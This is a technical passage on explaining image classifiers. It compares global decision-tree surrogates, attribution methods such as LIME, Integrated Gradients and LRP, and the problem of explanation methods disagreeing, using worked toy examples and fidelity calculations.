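Yuan and colleagues propose a method called VTRACE. FlashTrace is an earlier method for tracing influence through written reasoning. On images alone, AttnLRP beat the six other existing methods in the comparison, including attention rollout. With image and text together, it fell behind FlashTrace. Yuan and colleagues find that existing methods tend to rank visual evidence too low compared with text, and that they miss evidence that reaches the answer through many intermediate reasoning steps.

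Those difficulties would not arise in an ordinary vision transformer that assigns a single label to a photograph. But the test concerned the probability of an entire written response, so it does not show how well AttnLRP separates evidence for a pedestrian from evidence for a cyclist in the same street scene.

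## Global decision trees as readable copies of a classifier

Saliency maps, LIME and LRP each explain a classifier's decision about one image at a time, whereas a global decision tree is a surrogate for the whole classifier. The tree consists of yes/no tests that lead every image to a label, and software chooses the tests so that these labels match the classifier's as often as possible. An engineer can read the tests and look for any that should not be there, such as a test for snow on the path to "wolf".

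### Growing and reading a tree

The first test in a tree, called the root, might be whether the image contains a wheel. Each answer leads either to another test or to a leaf, which holds a label. To explain one prediction, a reader follows the path from the root to a leaf and joins the answers with "and". For example, if the image has no wheel and has an eyebrow, the tree labels it "person". All the paths together describe the whole tree.

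CART (Classification and Regression Trees), a standard algorithm, picks the best test at each point without looking ahead. A good test separates the classes. One measure of how mixed a group of images is, the Gini impurity, is

G = 1 − Σ p(c)²

where p(c) is the share of the group that belongs to class c. Suppose a group contains 50 cars and 50 people, so that G is 0.5. The wheel test puts 45 cars and 5 people with bicycles on one side, and 5 cars and 45 people on the other. Each side has an impurity of 1 − 0.9² − 0.1² = 0.18, so the test lowers the impurity by 0.32. A test for sky that divides both classes equally does not lower it at all. CART takes the test with the largest drop and repeats the search on each side, until the groups are pure or the tree reaches a size limit.

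Copying a network requires only one change, which is to replace the true labels with the network's own:

1. Run the network on a large set of images and record its labels.
2. Describe each image by the features that the tree may test.
3. Grow a tree that predicts the network's labels from these features.
4. On images kept out of step 3, count how often the tree and the network give the same label. This share is the tree's fidelity.

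Fidelity measures how closely a copy matches the network, not how accurately it predicts the true labels. If the network calls a husky in snow a wolf, a faithful copy makes the same mistake. A copy can match a network closely but do worse on the real task, as *Faithful to What?* (2025) found with a linear surrogate for a network that predicted medical insurance costs.

### TREPAN and the use of extra queries

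As a decision tree grows, it has fewer images from which to choose each new test. If each test divides its images evenly, 10,000 images leave about 39 in each group after eight tests, too few to choose the next test reliably. Someone copying a network can get around this by creating more inputs, because the network can label any input.

*Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) introduced TREPAN, an algorithm that makes use of this. Before choosing a test, TREPAN counts the training examples that have reached that point in the tree. If there are fewer than a set minimum (1,000 in the paper's experiments), it generates artificial inputs that satisfy all the tests on the path so far and has the network label them.

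TREPAN also differs from CART in the order in which it grows the tree. It next expands the node with the highest value of

priority = reach × (1 − fidelity)

where reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the node, and fidelity is the tree's agreement with the network on those inputs. Its tests can combine several conditions, for example "at least two of: wheel, windscreen, number plate". It stops dividing a group when it is 95% confident that the network gives at least 95% of the group the same label.

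Craven and Shavlik tried TREPAN on congressional voting records, heart-disease data and two DNA problems. The trees agreed with the networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of test cases and had 9 to 12 tests on average. On one of the DNA problems, the TREPAN tree had 10 tests and was 91.4% accurate, while a tree grown directly from the true labels with C4.5, another standard algorithm, had 155 tests and was 90.3% accurate. The TREPAN tree's tests were longer, however.

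None of these problems involved images, and none had more than 64 features, whereas a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. TREPAN also creates artificial inputs by drawing each feature separately from the range of values it takes in the training data. If the features were pixels, these inputs would look like television static, and the network's labels for them would be little evidence of how it handles photographs.

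Bastani and colleagues generate more realistic inputs by fitting a mixture of normal distributions to the training data and sampling from the part of the mixture that satisfies the tests on the path. They prove that, as the number of samples grows, the tree converges to the one the same procedure would grow from unlimited samples. The theorem does not guarantee that this tree matches the network well, which depends on the tree's size and on whether its tests suit the network.

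Convergence matters because two runs can otherwise produce different explanations of the same model. On a model of diabetes risk, two trees shared 52% of their nodes on average when grown with 2,000 samples per test, and 67% with 20,000, so about a third still differed between runs. An older method, which discards samples that do not fit the path, gave 22% and 25%. On raw photographs, the newer method's sampler would have much the same weakness as TREPAN's, because it treats pixels as independent within each mixture component.

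Other work improves the search for the tree rather than the samples, though it still needs useful features for the tree to test. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, points out that exact solvers for decision trees can take a network's labels as input and find the tree of a given size that best matches them. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) gives an algorithm that uses a network's internal structure to extract a tree faster than the best known methods that only query the network.

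### Why single pixels do not work

A tree over raw pixels might begin by testing whether the pixel in row 100, column 150 is brighter than 130. That pixel may show sky in one photograph and a coat in the next. A small camera movement can change the result of the test without changing what is in the scene. Nobody can check such a rule against their knowledge of pedestrians, even if the tree closely matches the network.

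Pixel tests are also a poor fit for the way networks compute. Even the four-pixel classifier separates "cat" from "dog" with a slanted boundary in the space of possible images. A test on one pixel can only cut that space at a right angle to one of its axes, so a tree has to approximate the slant with many small steps.

A readable tree needs features that mean the same thing in every image. For this, researchers have tried learned templates, filters that respond to parts of objects, and named concepts.

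### Soft trees with learned templates

In the soft decision tree of Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, each test is a template covering the whole image. Node i multiplies every pixel by a learned weight, adds the results, and turns the total into a probability of taking the right-hand branch:

pᵢ(x) = σ(β(x·wᵢ + bᵢ)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

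A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and with β = 1 a total of 2 gives 0.88. A larger β makes the decisions sharper. Each leaf holds a fixed set of class probabilities, and the chance of reaching a leaf is the product of the branch probabilities along its path. Because the branches are soft, training can adjust all the templates at once by gradient descent. Training tended to stall with some nodes sending nearly every image down the same branch, so Frosst and Hinton added a penalty for uneven use of the two branches.

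On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a convolutional network reached an accuracy of 99.21%. A soft tree with eight levels of tests reached 94.45% when trained on the true labels, and 96.76% when trained on a blend of the true labels and the network's predictions. Frosst and Hinton don't report the second tree's fidelity, the share of images on which it agrees with the network, but the accuracies limit it to a narrow range. The tree and the network must disagree on at least 99.21 − 96.76 = 2.45% of the images. They can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which is at most 0.79 + 3.24 = 4.03% of the images. Fidelity is therefore between 96.0% and 97.6%.

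A tree of this depth has 255 templates of 784 weights each. Frosst and Hinton take the label from the most probable leaf, so explaining one digit involves only eight templates. Averaging over all the leaves would be slightly more accurate, but every explanation would then involve all 255. In a smaller tree of four levels, one template separates 3 from 8 by responding to the two areas where extra strokes would close the 3.

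This template is easy to understand because MNIST digits are centred and about the same size. A pedestrian can appear anywhere in a photograph and at any size, so a fixed template over the whole frame has the same problem as a single pixel. Much of the later use of soft trees is outside vision. For example, *Soft Decision Tree classifier* (Shamir, 2025) provides a new software version and illustrates it on heart-failure data.

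Frosst and Hinton intend the tree to replace the network, not to explain it. They say it imitates the network's outputs but "works in a completely different way". Bastani and colleagues instead hold that a close copy mirrors the original's computation, but a reader of the tree is safer assuming that the two work differently.

### Trees over part-detecting filters

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees*, build their trees from the network's filters. Filters in ordinary networks often respond to a mixture of parts and textures, so they alter the last convolutional layer and add a term to the training objective that rewards each filter for responding at a single place in the image, or nowhere. A filter trained this way tends to respond to one part, such as a bird's head, and a person then labels each filter with the name of a part.

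For each image, the method approximates the class score as a weighted sum of filter strengths, using the gradient as the weights. The tree grows from the bottom up, starting with every training image of the class as its own leaf with its own list of weights. The algorithm repeatedly merges groups with similar lists, and each merged node keeps an average list with the less important filters removed. One node might cover standing birds, which the network classifies mainly by the head, and another flying birds, which it classifies by the wings.

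These nodes hold weights rather than yes/no tests. To place a new image in the tree, the software computes the network's gradient for that image and follows the nodes whose weights are most similar to that gradient. The tree therefore cannot label an image without the network, and *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning* (2018) states that the tree "is not designed for classification".

The table gives the results for VGG-16 on 30 kinds of animals, with a separate network and tree for each. Overlap measures how closely the filter contributions given by the tree match those computed for the individual image, with 1 being a perfect match. The networks themselves were 96.7% accurate.

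| Level of the tree | Average number of nodes | Overlap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 4.8 | 0.23 | 94.4% |
| 10th | 69.1 | 0.36 | 88.7% |
| 100th | 402.1 | 0.65 | 88.7% |
| Leaves | One per training image | 1.00 | 87.8% |

The five or so nodes that a person could take in at a glance classify well but describe individual predictions poorly. On other networks and datasets, the overlap at this level ranged from 0.21 to 0.47. The overlap at the leaves is necessarily perfect because each leaf stores the weights of its own image.

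Retraining is a bigger obstacle for an engineer whose classifier is already in use, because the tree describes the retrained network, which may rely on different features from the original. The extra training term also does not work with skip connections, the shortcuts between layers in residual networks such as ResNet-50.

### Trees over concepts

A concept is a property that people have a word for, such as "wheel" or "sky". In *Extracting Interpretable Concept-Based Decision Trees from CNNs*, Chyung, Tsang and Liu (2019) use concepts to explain a network without retraining it, although they need white-box access. They start with over 60,000 images labelled for colours, materials, objects and scenes, and keep the roughly 200 concepts that have at least 1,000 examples. For each concept, they train a linear classifier to detect it from the activations of a hidden layer, and they discard any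 detector with an accuracy below 75%. The remaining detectors turn each new image into a list of ones and zeros, and CART grows a tree that predicts the network's labels from these lists.

For a ResNet-50 that sorted photographs into flowers, dogs, cars and people, a global decision tree with at most five tests per path agreed with the network on 91.3% of images. The tree classified an image as "car" if it contained a wheel, and as "person" if it contained an eyebrow but no wheel.

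The concept names at the nodes of such a tree are less reliable than its fidelity suggests. In the layer used, the detectors were 84.4% accurate on average. If their errors were independent, all five tests on a path would be correct for only about 43% of images. These errors do not lower fidelity, because CART learns from the detectors' outputs, right or wrong. A node marked "eyebrow" tests whether the eyebrow detector fires, and it may fire for any face. A detector also does not show that the network uses the concept. The activations may record the presence of sky, and the tree may use this to predict "airplane", even if the network would give the same label without the sky.

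Other methods find the concepts automatically. *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree* (Mutahar and Miller, 2022) presents TreeICE, which breaks down the last layer's feature maps into a small number of recurring patterns and scores each image on each pattern. Each node of the tree compares one score with a threshold and illustrates the pattern with five images that score highly on it. For a ResNet-50 that recognises bird species, the trees gave the same label as the network on 78.7% of images, averaged over tests with 5 to 30 patterns and 4 to 14 species, while a linear surrogate using the same patterns agreed with the network on 88.9%.

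The comparison below covers only trees for images. The fidelity given for Frosst and Hinton is the range calculated above. Mutahar and Miller measured accuracy on separate trees trained on the true labels.

| Source | What a node uses | Task | Network's accuracy | Tree's accuracy | Fidelity | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frosst and Hinton | Template over all pixels | 10 digits | 99.2% | 96.8% | 96.0–97.6% | 8 levels, 255 templates |
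| Zhang and colleagues | Part-detecting filters | One animal against other images | 96.7% | 94.4% | Not measured as agreement | About 5 nodes at the 2nd level |
| Chyung and colleagues | Named concepts | 4 classes | – | – | 91.3% | 5 levels, at most 31 tests |
| Mutahar and Miller | Automatic concepts | 4–14 bird species | 97.8% | 78.7% | 78.7% | At most 10 levels |

The tasks are too different for a ranking, but the templates have the highest fidelity and would be the hardest to read on photographs. Even the concept trees handle at most 14 classes, while standard benchmarks for image classifiers have a thousand.

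### Concept features in 2025 and 2026

Recent work gives more reason to name nodes carefully. Researchers commonly name an automatic feature by looking at the image patches where it is most active. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, found that in vision transformers these patches often do not cause the activation, because attention mixes information from the whole image. One feature seemed to respond to an open mouth but also required eyes and a nose, so a tree node labelled "open mouth" would describe the wrong rule.

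Some features may have no good name. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, matched several features of an aircraft classifier to recognisable structures, but others responded to several unrelated patterns. The concepts can instead come from a vision-language model, which relates images to text. However, when *ConceptSMILE* (2026) altered regions of retinal photographs, the concept scores from a vision-language model changed less predictably than those from a model that outlines structures such as blood vessels. A tree that used the vision-language model's scores as inputs would be subject to the same variability.

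Much of the newest work on concept trees builds the tree into the classifier, so there is no separate classifier to copy. *ConceptTree* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to label training images with concepts such as whether a door is open, then trains a tree on the learned concepts to choose a robot's next action. A person can correct a wrong concept value and see the decision change. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (Bénard, Arfib and colleagues, 2026) derives compact rules over concept scores from a large set of trees.

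*Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) describes a tree that can pass difficult images to a black box. On photographs of birds, a tree with eight levels matched the accuracy of a standard concept model whose final stage was a small neural network, and gave sufficient explanations for 57% of the images. It did not do so for the other 43%, so a large part of a hard visual task may be beyond a short list of rules, even when the designers are free to choose the whole model.

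### Trees for one image and networks built as trees

Tree-LIME and LIMEtree have similar names to the methods above, but they are versions of LIME that produce local explanations by fitting a small tree instead of a linear model. Shi, Zhang and Fan (2019) introduced Tree-LIME in *Explaining the Predictions of Any Image Classifier via Decision Trees*. Their tree for a photograph of a chameleon predicts a probability of 0.991 if superpixels 28, 22 and 30 are all visible. As with SP-LIME, the superpixel numbers do not carry over to other photographs, so these trees cannot be combined into a global one.

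The tree solves a problem with linear LIME, which gave the same weights to a zebra detector that needs both stripes and a mane as to one for which either is enough. When the stripes are hidden, the tree for the first detector goes straight to a low probability, while the tree for the second tests for the mane.

For a photograph that the network labelled "table lamp" with a probability of 0.48, Tree-LIME predicted 0.43 and linear LIME 0.63. But the comparison favours Tree-LIME, because it sets the depth of its tree using the difference between its prediction and the network's probability.

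LIMEtree (Sokol and Flach, 2020) covers several classes in a single tree, so users can see how the same change affects each one. Sokol and Flach illustrate the weakness of linear LIME with a photograph of a dog, in which two neighbouring superpixels had weights of 0.4 and 0.3. The network was 77% confident with only the first visible, and adding the second raised this by just 4 points. They show that their tree can match the network perfectly under certain conditions. With 11 superpixels, though, a tree that matches the network on every combination of them could need up to 2,048 leaves.

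Other designs make the network itself work like a tree. A neural-backed decision tree, cited in *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022), replaces a network's final layer with a series of decisions between groups of classes. In ProtoTree (Nauta et al., 2021), each node tests whether some part of the image resembles a learned example. *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) lists ProtoTree among concept models that learn a tree structure. Because these trees make the predictions themselves, they don't need to be faithful to another model, but they also cannot explain a classifier that is already in use.

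### What a global tree takes for granted

A global tree is informative only if its features keep their meaning from image to image, and it can contain only the features someone supplied. If a classifier relies on a hospital's stamp in the corner of an X-ray and the list of concepts doesn't include stamps, the tree will either use listed concepts that correlate with the stamp or lose fidelity to the classifier. In experiments by Chyung and colleagues and by Mutahar and Miller, the trees improved little beyond ten levels, which suggests that the features limited them more than the number of tests did.

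The images used to grow and check the tree also have to cover the conditions in which the network will be used. A network may rely on legs during the day and reflective clothing at night, and a tree grown from daytime images would contain nothing about reflective clothing. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) warns that a global surrogate can smooth away such differences, and recommends flagging the regions where the surrogate is unreliable.

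Finally, people have to be able to read the tree. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) argues that a surrogate should be as simple as possible because it represents the reasoning a person would have to do in their head. A tree with five levels has up to 32 leaves, and one with ten has up to 1,024. A person can easily follow one path of ten tests, but checking a thousand paths for a dangerous rule is much harder, and that check is the main reason to want a global explanation.

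### How 95% fidelity can hide a dangerous class

Fidelity is an average over images, so common classes dominate it. Suppose a network for a vehicle labels 10,000 road images, and 100 of them, or 1%, as "pedestrian". The tree never outputs "pedestrian" at all:

| Network's label | Images | Disagreements | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| Anything else | 9,900 | 400 | 96.0% |
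| All images | 10,000 | 500 | 95.0% |

If a decision tree matched the network on every image except the 1% that show people, its fidelity would be 99%. A reader who knew only that overall figure would think the tree a good copy, although it contains nothing about how the network recognises people.

An engineer would probably notice that the label was missing, but the opposite case is harder to spot. Suppose 100 images show pedestrians, and the network misses 60 of them because they are in the dark. A tree with the sensible rule "legs and a head, therefore pedestrian" labels all 100 correctly. The 60 disagreements lower the tree's fidelity by only 0.6 points, and the engineer reads a safe rule that the network does not follow.

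TREPAN's way of growing a tree can make this worse. A node that 1% of the inputs reach, and where the tree is always wrong, has a priority of 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. A node that 20% of the inputs reach, and where the tree is wrong 5% of the time, has the same priority, 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. If the size limit is tight, the algorithm may stop before it gets to the rare class.

Some measures are more sensitive. For problems with two classes, Bastani and colleagues report an F₁ score, which combines the share of the tree's positive labels that are right with the share of positive cases the tree finds. With "pedestrian" as the positive class, the tree in the table would score 0. *ReasonX* (2026) attaches a fidelity to each leaf, so users can see which rules to distrust. This works if the rare images are concentrated in a few leaves. If all 100 fall into a leaf with 1,900 images of empty road, that leaf's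 fidelity can still be 95%.

The most direct remedy is to measure fidelity separately for each dangerous class, both on the images that the network assigns to the class and on those that truly belong to it. To be 95% confident that the tree and the network agree on at least 99% of pedestrians, an engineer needs 299 randomly chosen pedestrian images with no disagreements. If pedestrians appear in 1% of road images, the engineer would have to collect about 30,000 road images, or deliberately seek out pedestrians in all the conditions where the vehicle will drive.

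## What the four kinds of output can and cannot tell apart

Two classifiers can give the same score to a photograph but very different scores when part of it is covered. Only some explanation methods reveal this difference. The reasons are easiest to see on classifiers small enough to work out by hand.

### Two toy classifiers

Imagine a picture with three regions. Region 1 shows a pedestrian's head, region 2 the legs and region 3 the road. Each region is a single number x, which is 1 when the region is visible and 0 when it is black. Two classifiers compute a score for "pedestrian":

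- Both needed: S = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- Either suffices: S = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

Both classifiers output 1 when everything is visible and 0 when the head and legs are blacked out. When only the head or only the legs are visible, the first classifier outputs 0 and the second outputs 1. Neither uses the road. A parked car in front of the legs would therefore make the first classifier miss the pedestrian but would not affect the second.

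The table shows how each method explains the picture with all three regions visible. The numbers are for the head, the legs and the road, in that order.

| Method | Both needed | Either suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| LIME, all eight combinations | 0.5, 0.5, 0 (constant −0.25) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 (constant 0.25) |
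| LRP, basic rule | 1, 1, 0 (bias −1) | 0, 0, 0 (bias 1) |
| LRP, alpha 1, beta 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 (bias 0) | 0, 0, 0 (bias 1) |
| Decision tree | Pedestrian if head and legs | Pedestrian if head or legs |

**Gradient.** In the first classifier, the ReLU's input is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so it is on, and brightening the head or the legs raises the score at the same rate. In the second, the input is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, so the ReLU is off and the gradient is zero. The two maps differ, but the second gives the head and legs the same value as the road, which has no effect on the score. A zero gradient also does not prove that either cue alone is enough. The classifier S = 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2.5)) needs both head and legs, yet its gradient is also zero here because its score levels off before the regions reach full brightness.

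**Integrated Gradients.** This method averages the slope as the picture fades in from black, with every region at brightness α. In the first classifier, the slope for the head is 0 until α reaches 0.5 and 1 afterwards. In the second, it is 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 afterwards. Both average 0.5, so averaging removes the information that distinguishes the classifiers.

**LIME.** With equal weights and no penalty on large coefficients, a linear fit to all eight combinations of visible and black regions gives the head and legs 0.5 each, as it did for the zebra's stripes and mane. The constant equals the mean output minus half the sum of the coefficients, which is 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25 for the first classifier and 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25 for the second. A heatmap does not show the constant, and the quality of the fit does not distinguish the classifiers either, because R² is 2/3 for both.

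**LRP.** The first classifier's neuron has contributions of 1 from the head, 1 from the legs and −1 from the bias. The basic rule passes these on unchanged, so the head and legs receive 2 in total, although the score is only 1. The rule with alpha 1 and beta 0 leaves out the −1 and splits the score equally between the head and legs. In the second classifier, the hidden neuron's output is 0 and the whole score comes from the constant 1 in the final sum, so both rules assign all the relevance to that constant and the heatmap is blank.

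Attributions under the basic rule can also jump when the input changes slightly. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a neuron that computes ReLU(x − 10). When x is just above 10, multiplying the gradient by the input assigns about 10 to x and −10 to the bias, although the output is almost 0. When x is just below 10, both attributions are 0.

**Decision tree.** A tree grown on all eight combinations reproduces either classifier exactly with two tests. This requires "region 1" to mean the head in every picture, and it requires pictures in which the cues occur separately. If every training picture shows both head and legs or neither, a tree with the single test "is there a head?" has 100% fidelity to both classifiers, so the global explanation also fails to distinguish them.

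### Why one number per region is not enough

The maps are identical because of three properties that many people want attributions to have: they add up to the change in score from black, interchangeable regions receive equal amounts, and a region the classifier ignores receives zero. For each toy classifier, the total is 1, the head and legs are interchangeable, and the road has no effect, so the head and legs must each receive 0.5 and the road 0. Sundararajan and colleagues adopt all three requirements for Integrated Gradients, so the method cannot distinguish these two classifiers, however many steps it uses.

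Dropping a requirement does not solve the problem. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, ask for attributions that predict the effect of removing any group of n features, a property they call Sensitivity-n. For the classifier that needs both cues, removing the head, the legs or both lowers the score by 1, so the attributions would have to be 1 and 1 but add up to 1. For the other classifier, they would have to be 0 and 0 but add up to 1.

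Ancona and colleagues prove that the methods they study have this property for groups of every size only when the model behaves as a weighted sum. A single number per feature cannot describe how features interact. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) reaches a related result by writing attributions as terms of a Taylor expansion. It lists gradient times input and the epsilon rule of LRP among five methods that do not fully account for interactions.

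The same trade-off appears in a test by Ancona and colleagues on a handwritten digit. They ranked the pixels by the effect of blacking out each one alone and, separately, by Integrated Gradients, then removed pixels in each order, starting with the top-ranked. The single-pixel ranking changed the score faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the Integrated Gradients ranking had the larger effect. They attribute this to pixels in the same area being able to stand in for one another, so that removing one changes the score little but removing many lowers it. They also found that covering parts of a photograph with grey patches singled out the main subject only when the patches were large.

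A heatmap with a bright head and bright legs does not tell a safety engineer whether the classifier would still work with the legs hidden. The engineer can test this directly by running the classifier on four versions of the picture, with neither cue covered, only the head covered, only the legs covered, and both covered. The number of combinations doubles with each added cue, reaching 1,024 for ten cues. A small local tree, such as those Tree-LIME fits, can also express "and" and "or" relations between cues, but only for that one photograph.

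### When LRP is the gradient times the input

In the table, the basic rule of LRP gives the same values as the gradient. Every visible region has the value 1 here, so the gradient is also the gradient times the input, and in ReLU networks the basic rule always equals that product. The proof works backwards from the score, one layer at a time. Suppose that the relevance of neuron j equals its output aⱼ times gⱼ, the gradient of the score with respect to that output. This holds at the top, where the relevance is the score itself and the gradient is 1. The basic rule passes to input i the share

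(xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × aⱼgⱼ

where zⱼ is the neuron's weighted sum, including its bias. When a ReLU is on, its output aⱼ equals zⱼ, the two cancel, and the share is xᵢ × wᵢⱼgⱼ. When it is off, its relevance and the gradient through it are both zero. Adding up the shares from all the neurons gives xᵢ times the gradient for input i, and the same step applies to the next layer down.

Sarpong and Commey state the result only for networks without biases, but the proof by Ancona and colleagues also allows biases if each one keeps its own share of the relevance. The first toy classifier is an example. If its bias of −1 were instead spread equally over the three regions, as Bach and colleagues preferred for a single weighted sum, the relevances would be 0.67, 0.67 and −0.33. The total would still be correct, but the road's −0.33 would count as evidence against a pedestrian even though the classifier does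 not use the road.

The equality also depends on the activation function. Ancona and colleagues show that, for other functions, the epsilon rule is equivalent to a backward pass that replaces the slope with the ratio of a neuron's output to its weighted sum. Sigmoid and softplus, two smooth alternatives to ReLU, give a positive output when the weighted sum is zero, so this ratio can become very large. Ancona and colleagues found in their tests that the rule did not produce meaningful maps on networks with these functions.

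*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* points out that gradient times input involves no division, so where the equality holds, it gives the same map without the stabilising ε, a somewhat arbitrary constant that can dampen the result. Agreement between the two maps is then not independent confirmation, because both come from the same calculation.

Rules that treat positive and negative contributions differently are not equivalent to a gradient, and their maps can depend on how a network is built. "Either suffices" can also be written as

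S = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

which gives the same score for every possible brightness. With alpha 1 and beta 0, the final sum passes all the relevance to the first ReLU, and the map becomes 0.5, 0.5, 0 instead of 0, 0, 0. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this a defect. In their view, two networks with the same output for every input should receive the same attributions, a requirement they call implementation invariance. An engineer who wants to know about a network's internal structure may not mind the difference, but anyone who reads the heatmap as a description of the classifier's behaviour should.

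### When LIME resembles Integrated Gradients

LIME and Integrated Gradients also agree on both toy classifiers, and Garreau and Mardaoui explain why they often do so on real ones. They replace the classifier with a weighted sum whose weights are the average gradients between the photograph and LIME's replacement image. Their formula for LIME on a weighted sum then gives, for region j,

βⱼ ≈ Σ IGᵤ, over the pixels u in region j

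The baseline here is the replacement image, which by default fills each superpixel with its mean colour. This result therefore does not cover a comparison of default LIME with Integrated Gradients from a black baseline.

The approximation gets worse as networks become more complex. Garreau and Mardaoui compared the top five regions from the two methods on 1,000 images for each network, using the same overlap measure as Chaves.

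| Network | Images | Overlap of the top five |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | Small, 10 classes | 0.99 |
| 12 layers | Small, 10 classes | 0.71 |
| MobileNetV2 | Photographs, 1,000 classes | 0.43 |
| InceptionV3 | Photographs, 1,000 classes | 0.35 |
| Random choice from 60 regions | – | 0.05 |

An overlap of 0.35 means that the lists share two or three regions out of five. The coefficients were quite different even where the regions matched. The values also differ for a toy classifier that needs three cues, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), where Integrated Gradients gives each region 0.33 and LIME gives each 0.25.

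The link does not hold for classifiers that are not smooth. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so Integrated Gradients returns zero for every pixel, while LIME can still detect the effect of removing a region. For smooth networks, the approximation takes much less computation than LIME, using 20 gradient evaluations compared with 1,000 runs of the classifier.

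### The disagreement problem

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) measured how often explanations of the same prediction conflict. They began by interviewing 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on a prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most interviewees said explanations disagreed when they had different top features, ranked features in a different order or gave them opposite signs. All but one thought the raw values from different methods were not comparable.

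The study then compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. KernelSHAP is a variant of LIME whose weighting makes each coefficient the feature's average effect over every order in which the features could be added. The image test used 1,449 photographs and ResNet-18, a convolutional network.

LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90. They shared 95% of their top regions, and 82% of the top regions had the same rank and sign in both. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001, and other pairs of gradient methods also disagreed strongly. Sarpong and Commey cite a median correlation below 0.5 from this study, but that figure describes neither group of image results well.

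The contrast arises partly because LIME and KernelSHAP ranked regions taken from the dataset's object outlines, whereas the gradient methods ranked individual pixels, where small fluctuations can reorder thousands of neighbours. Krishna and colleagues did not compare LIME with a gradient method on images, and they did not test LRP or global trees.

Results on tabular data suggest that methods also disagree because they measure different things. For a network trained on criminal defendants' records, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but the methods in one pair disagreed strongly with those in the other. The first pair measures sensitivity, while the second estimates contributions relative to a baseline of zero.

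Later studies of images find moderate agreement. *Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation* (2026), a pilot study of blood-smear pictures, compared the areas highlighted by Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP (the family that includes KernelSHAP). On average, the shared area was 0.58 of the combined area. In one picture it was only 0.29. Grad-CAM marked a staining artefact at the edge, LIME marked the body of the parasite, and SHAP marked no clear area.

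The same method can also give different explanations for different networks. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) examined networks that predict how authentic people judge images to be. Grad-CAM maps from different architectures correlated only moderately, and much less than maps from networks with the same architecture. These differences may reflect real differences in how the networks work, since networks can reach similar outputs in different ways, as the toy classifiers do when everything is visible. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) describes similar findings in medical imaging, where heatmaps were seldom reproducible across architectures. It also cites a 2022 theorem that no single attribution method can faithfully approximate a model's behaviour everywhere.

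### What people do when explanations disagree

In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of explanations for the network trained on defendants' records. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the cases where it was an option and gradient times input in 7.0%. A third of the reasons they gave for their choices concerned the method's theory or how recent its paper was. In another 32%, participants said that one explanation matched their intuition better, which is a judgement of plausibility, not faithfulness.

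Fourteen participants had encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven of them followed personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, five had no way of resolving the conflict, and two used a measure such as fidelity. The paper's headline figure, that 86% of responses relied on arbitrary heuristics or had no answer, therefore comes from 12 people. This is weak evidence about the profession as a whole, though nothing in the interviews suggests that an accepted procedure existed.

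The malaria study proposes sending a prediction to a human reviewer when its heatmaps overlap little. Disagreement is a reasonable warning, but agreement is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. Integrated Gradients and LIME agree perfectly on both toy classifiers, yet neither method's maps show which classifier would miss a pedestrian behind a parked car.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains the model so that its explanations agree, with an adjustable setting for how much. This cannot help with a classifier already in use. The model's explanations could also agree more because it has come to behave more like a weighted sum, for which the methods give the same explanations. Higher agreement would then reflect a change in the model, not better explanations of the old one.

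Sarpong and Commey recommend investigating the disagreement in four steps:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output and use the same units, such as pixels or regions.
2. Compare their baselines and what each treats as a missing feature.
3. Rerun each method with more samples or steps to measure its approximation error.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the first three steps do not account for it.

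Many comparisons fail from the start because the methods explain different quantities over different image regions. For example, by default, Grad-CAM explains a class score on a coarse grid, while LIME explains a probability over superpixels.

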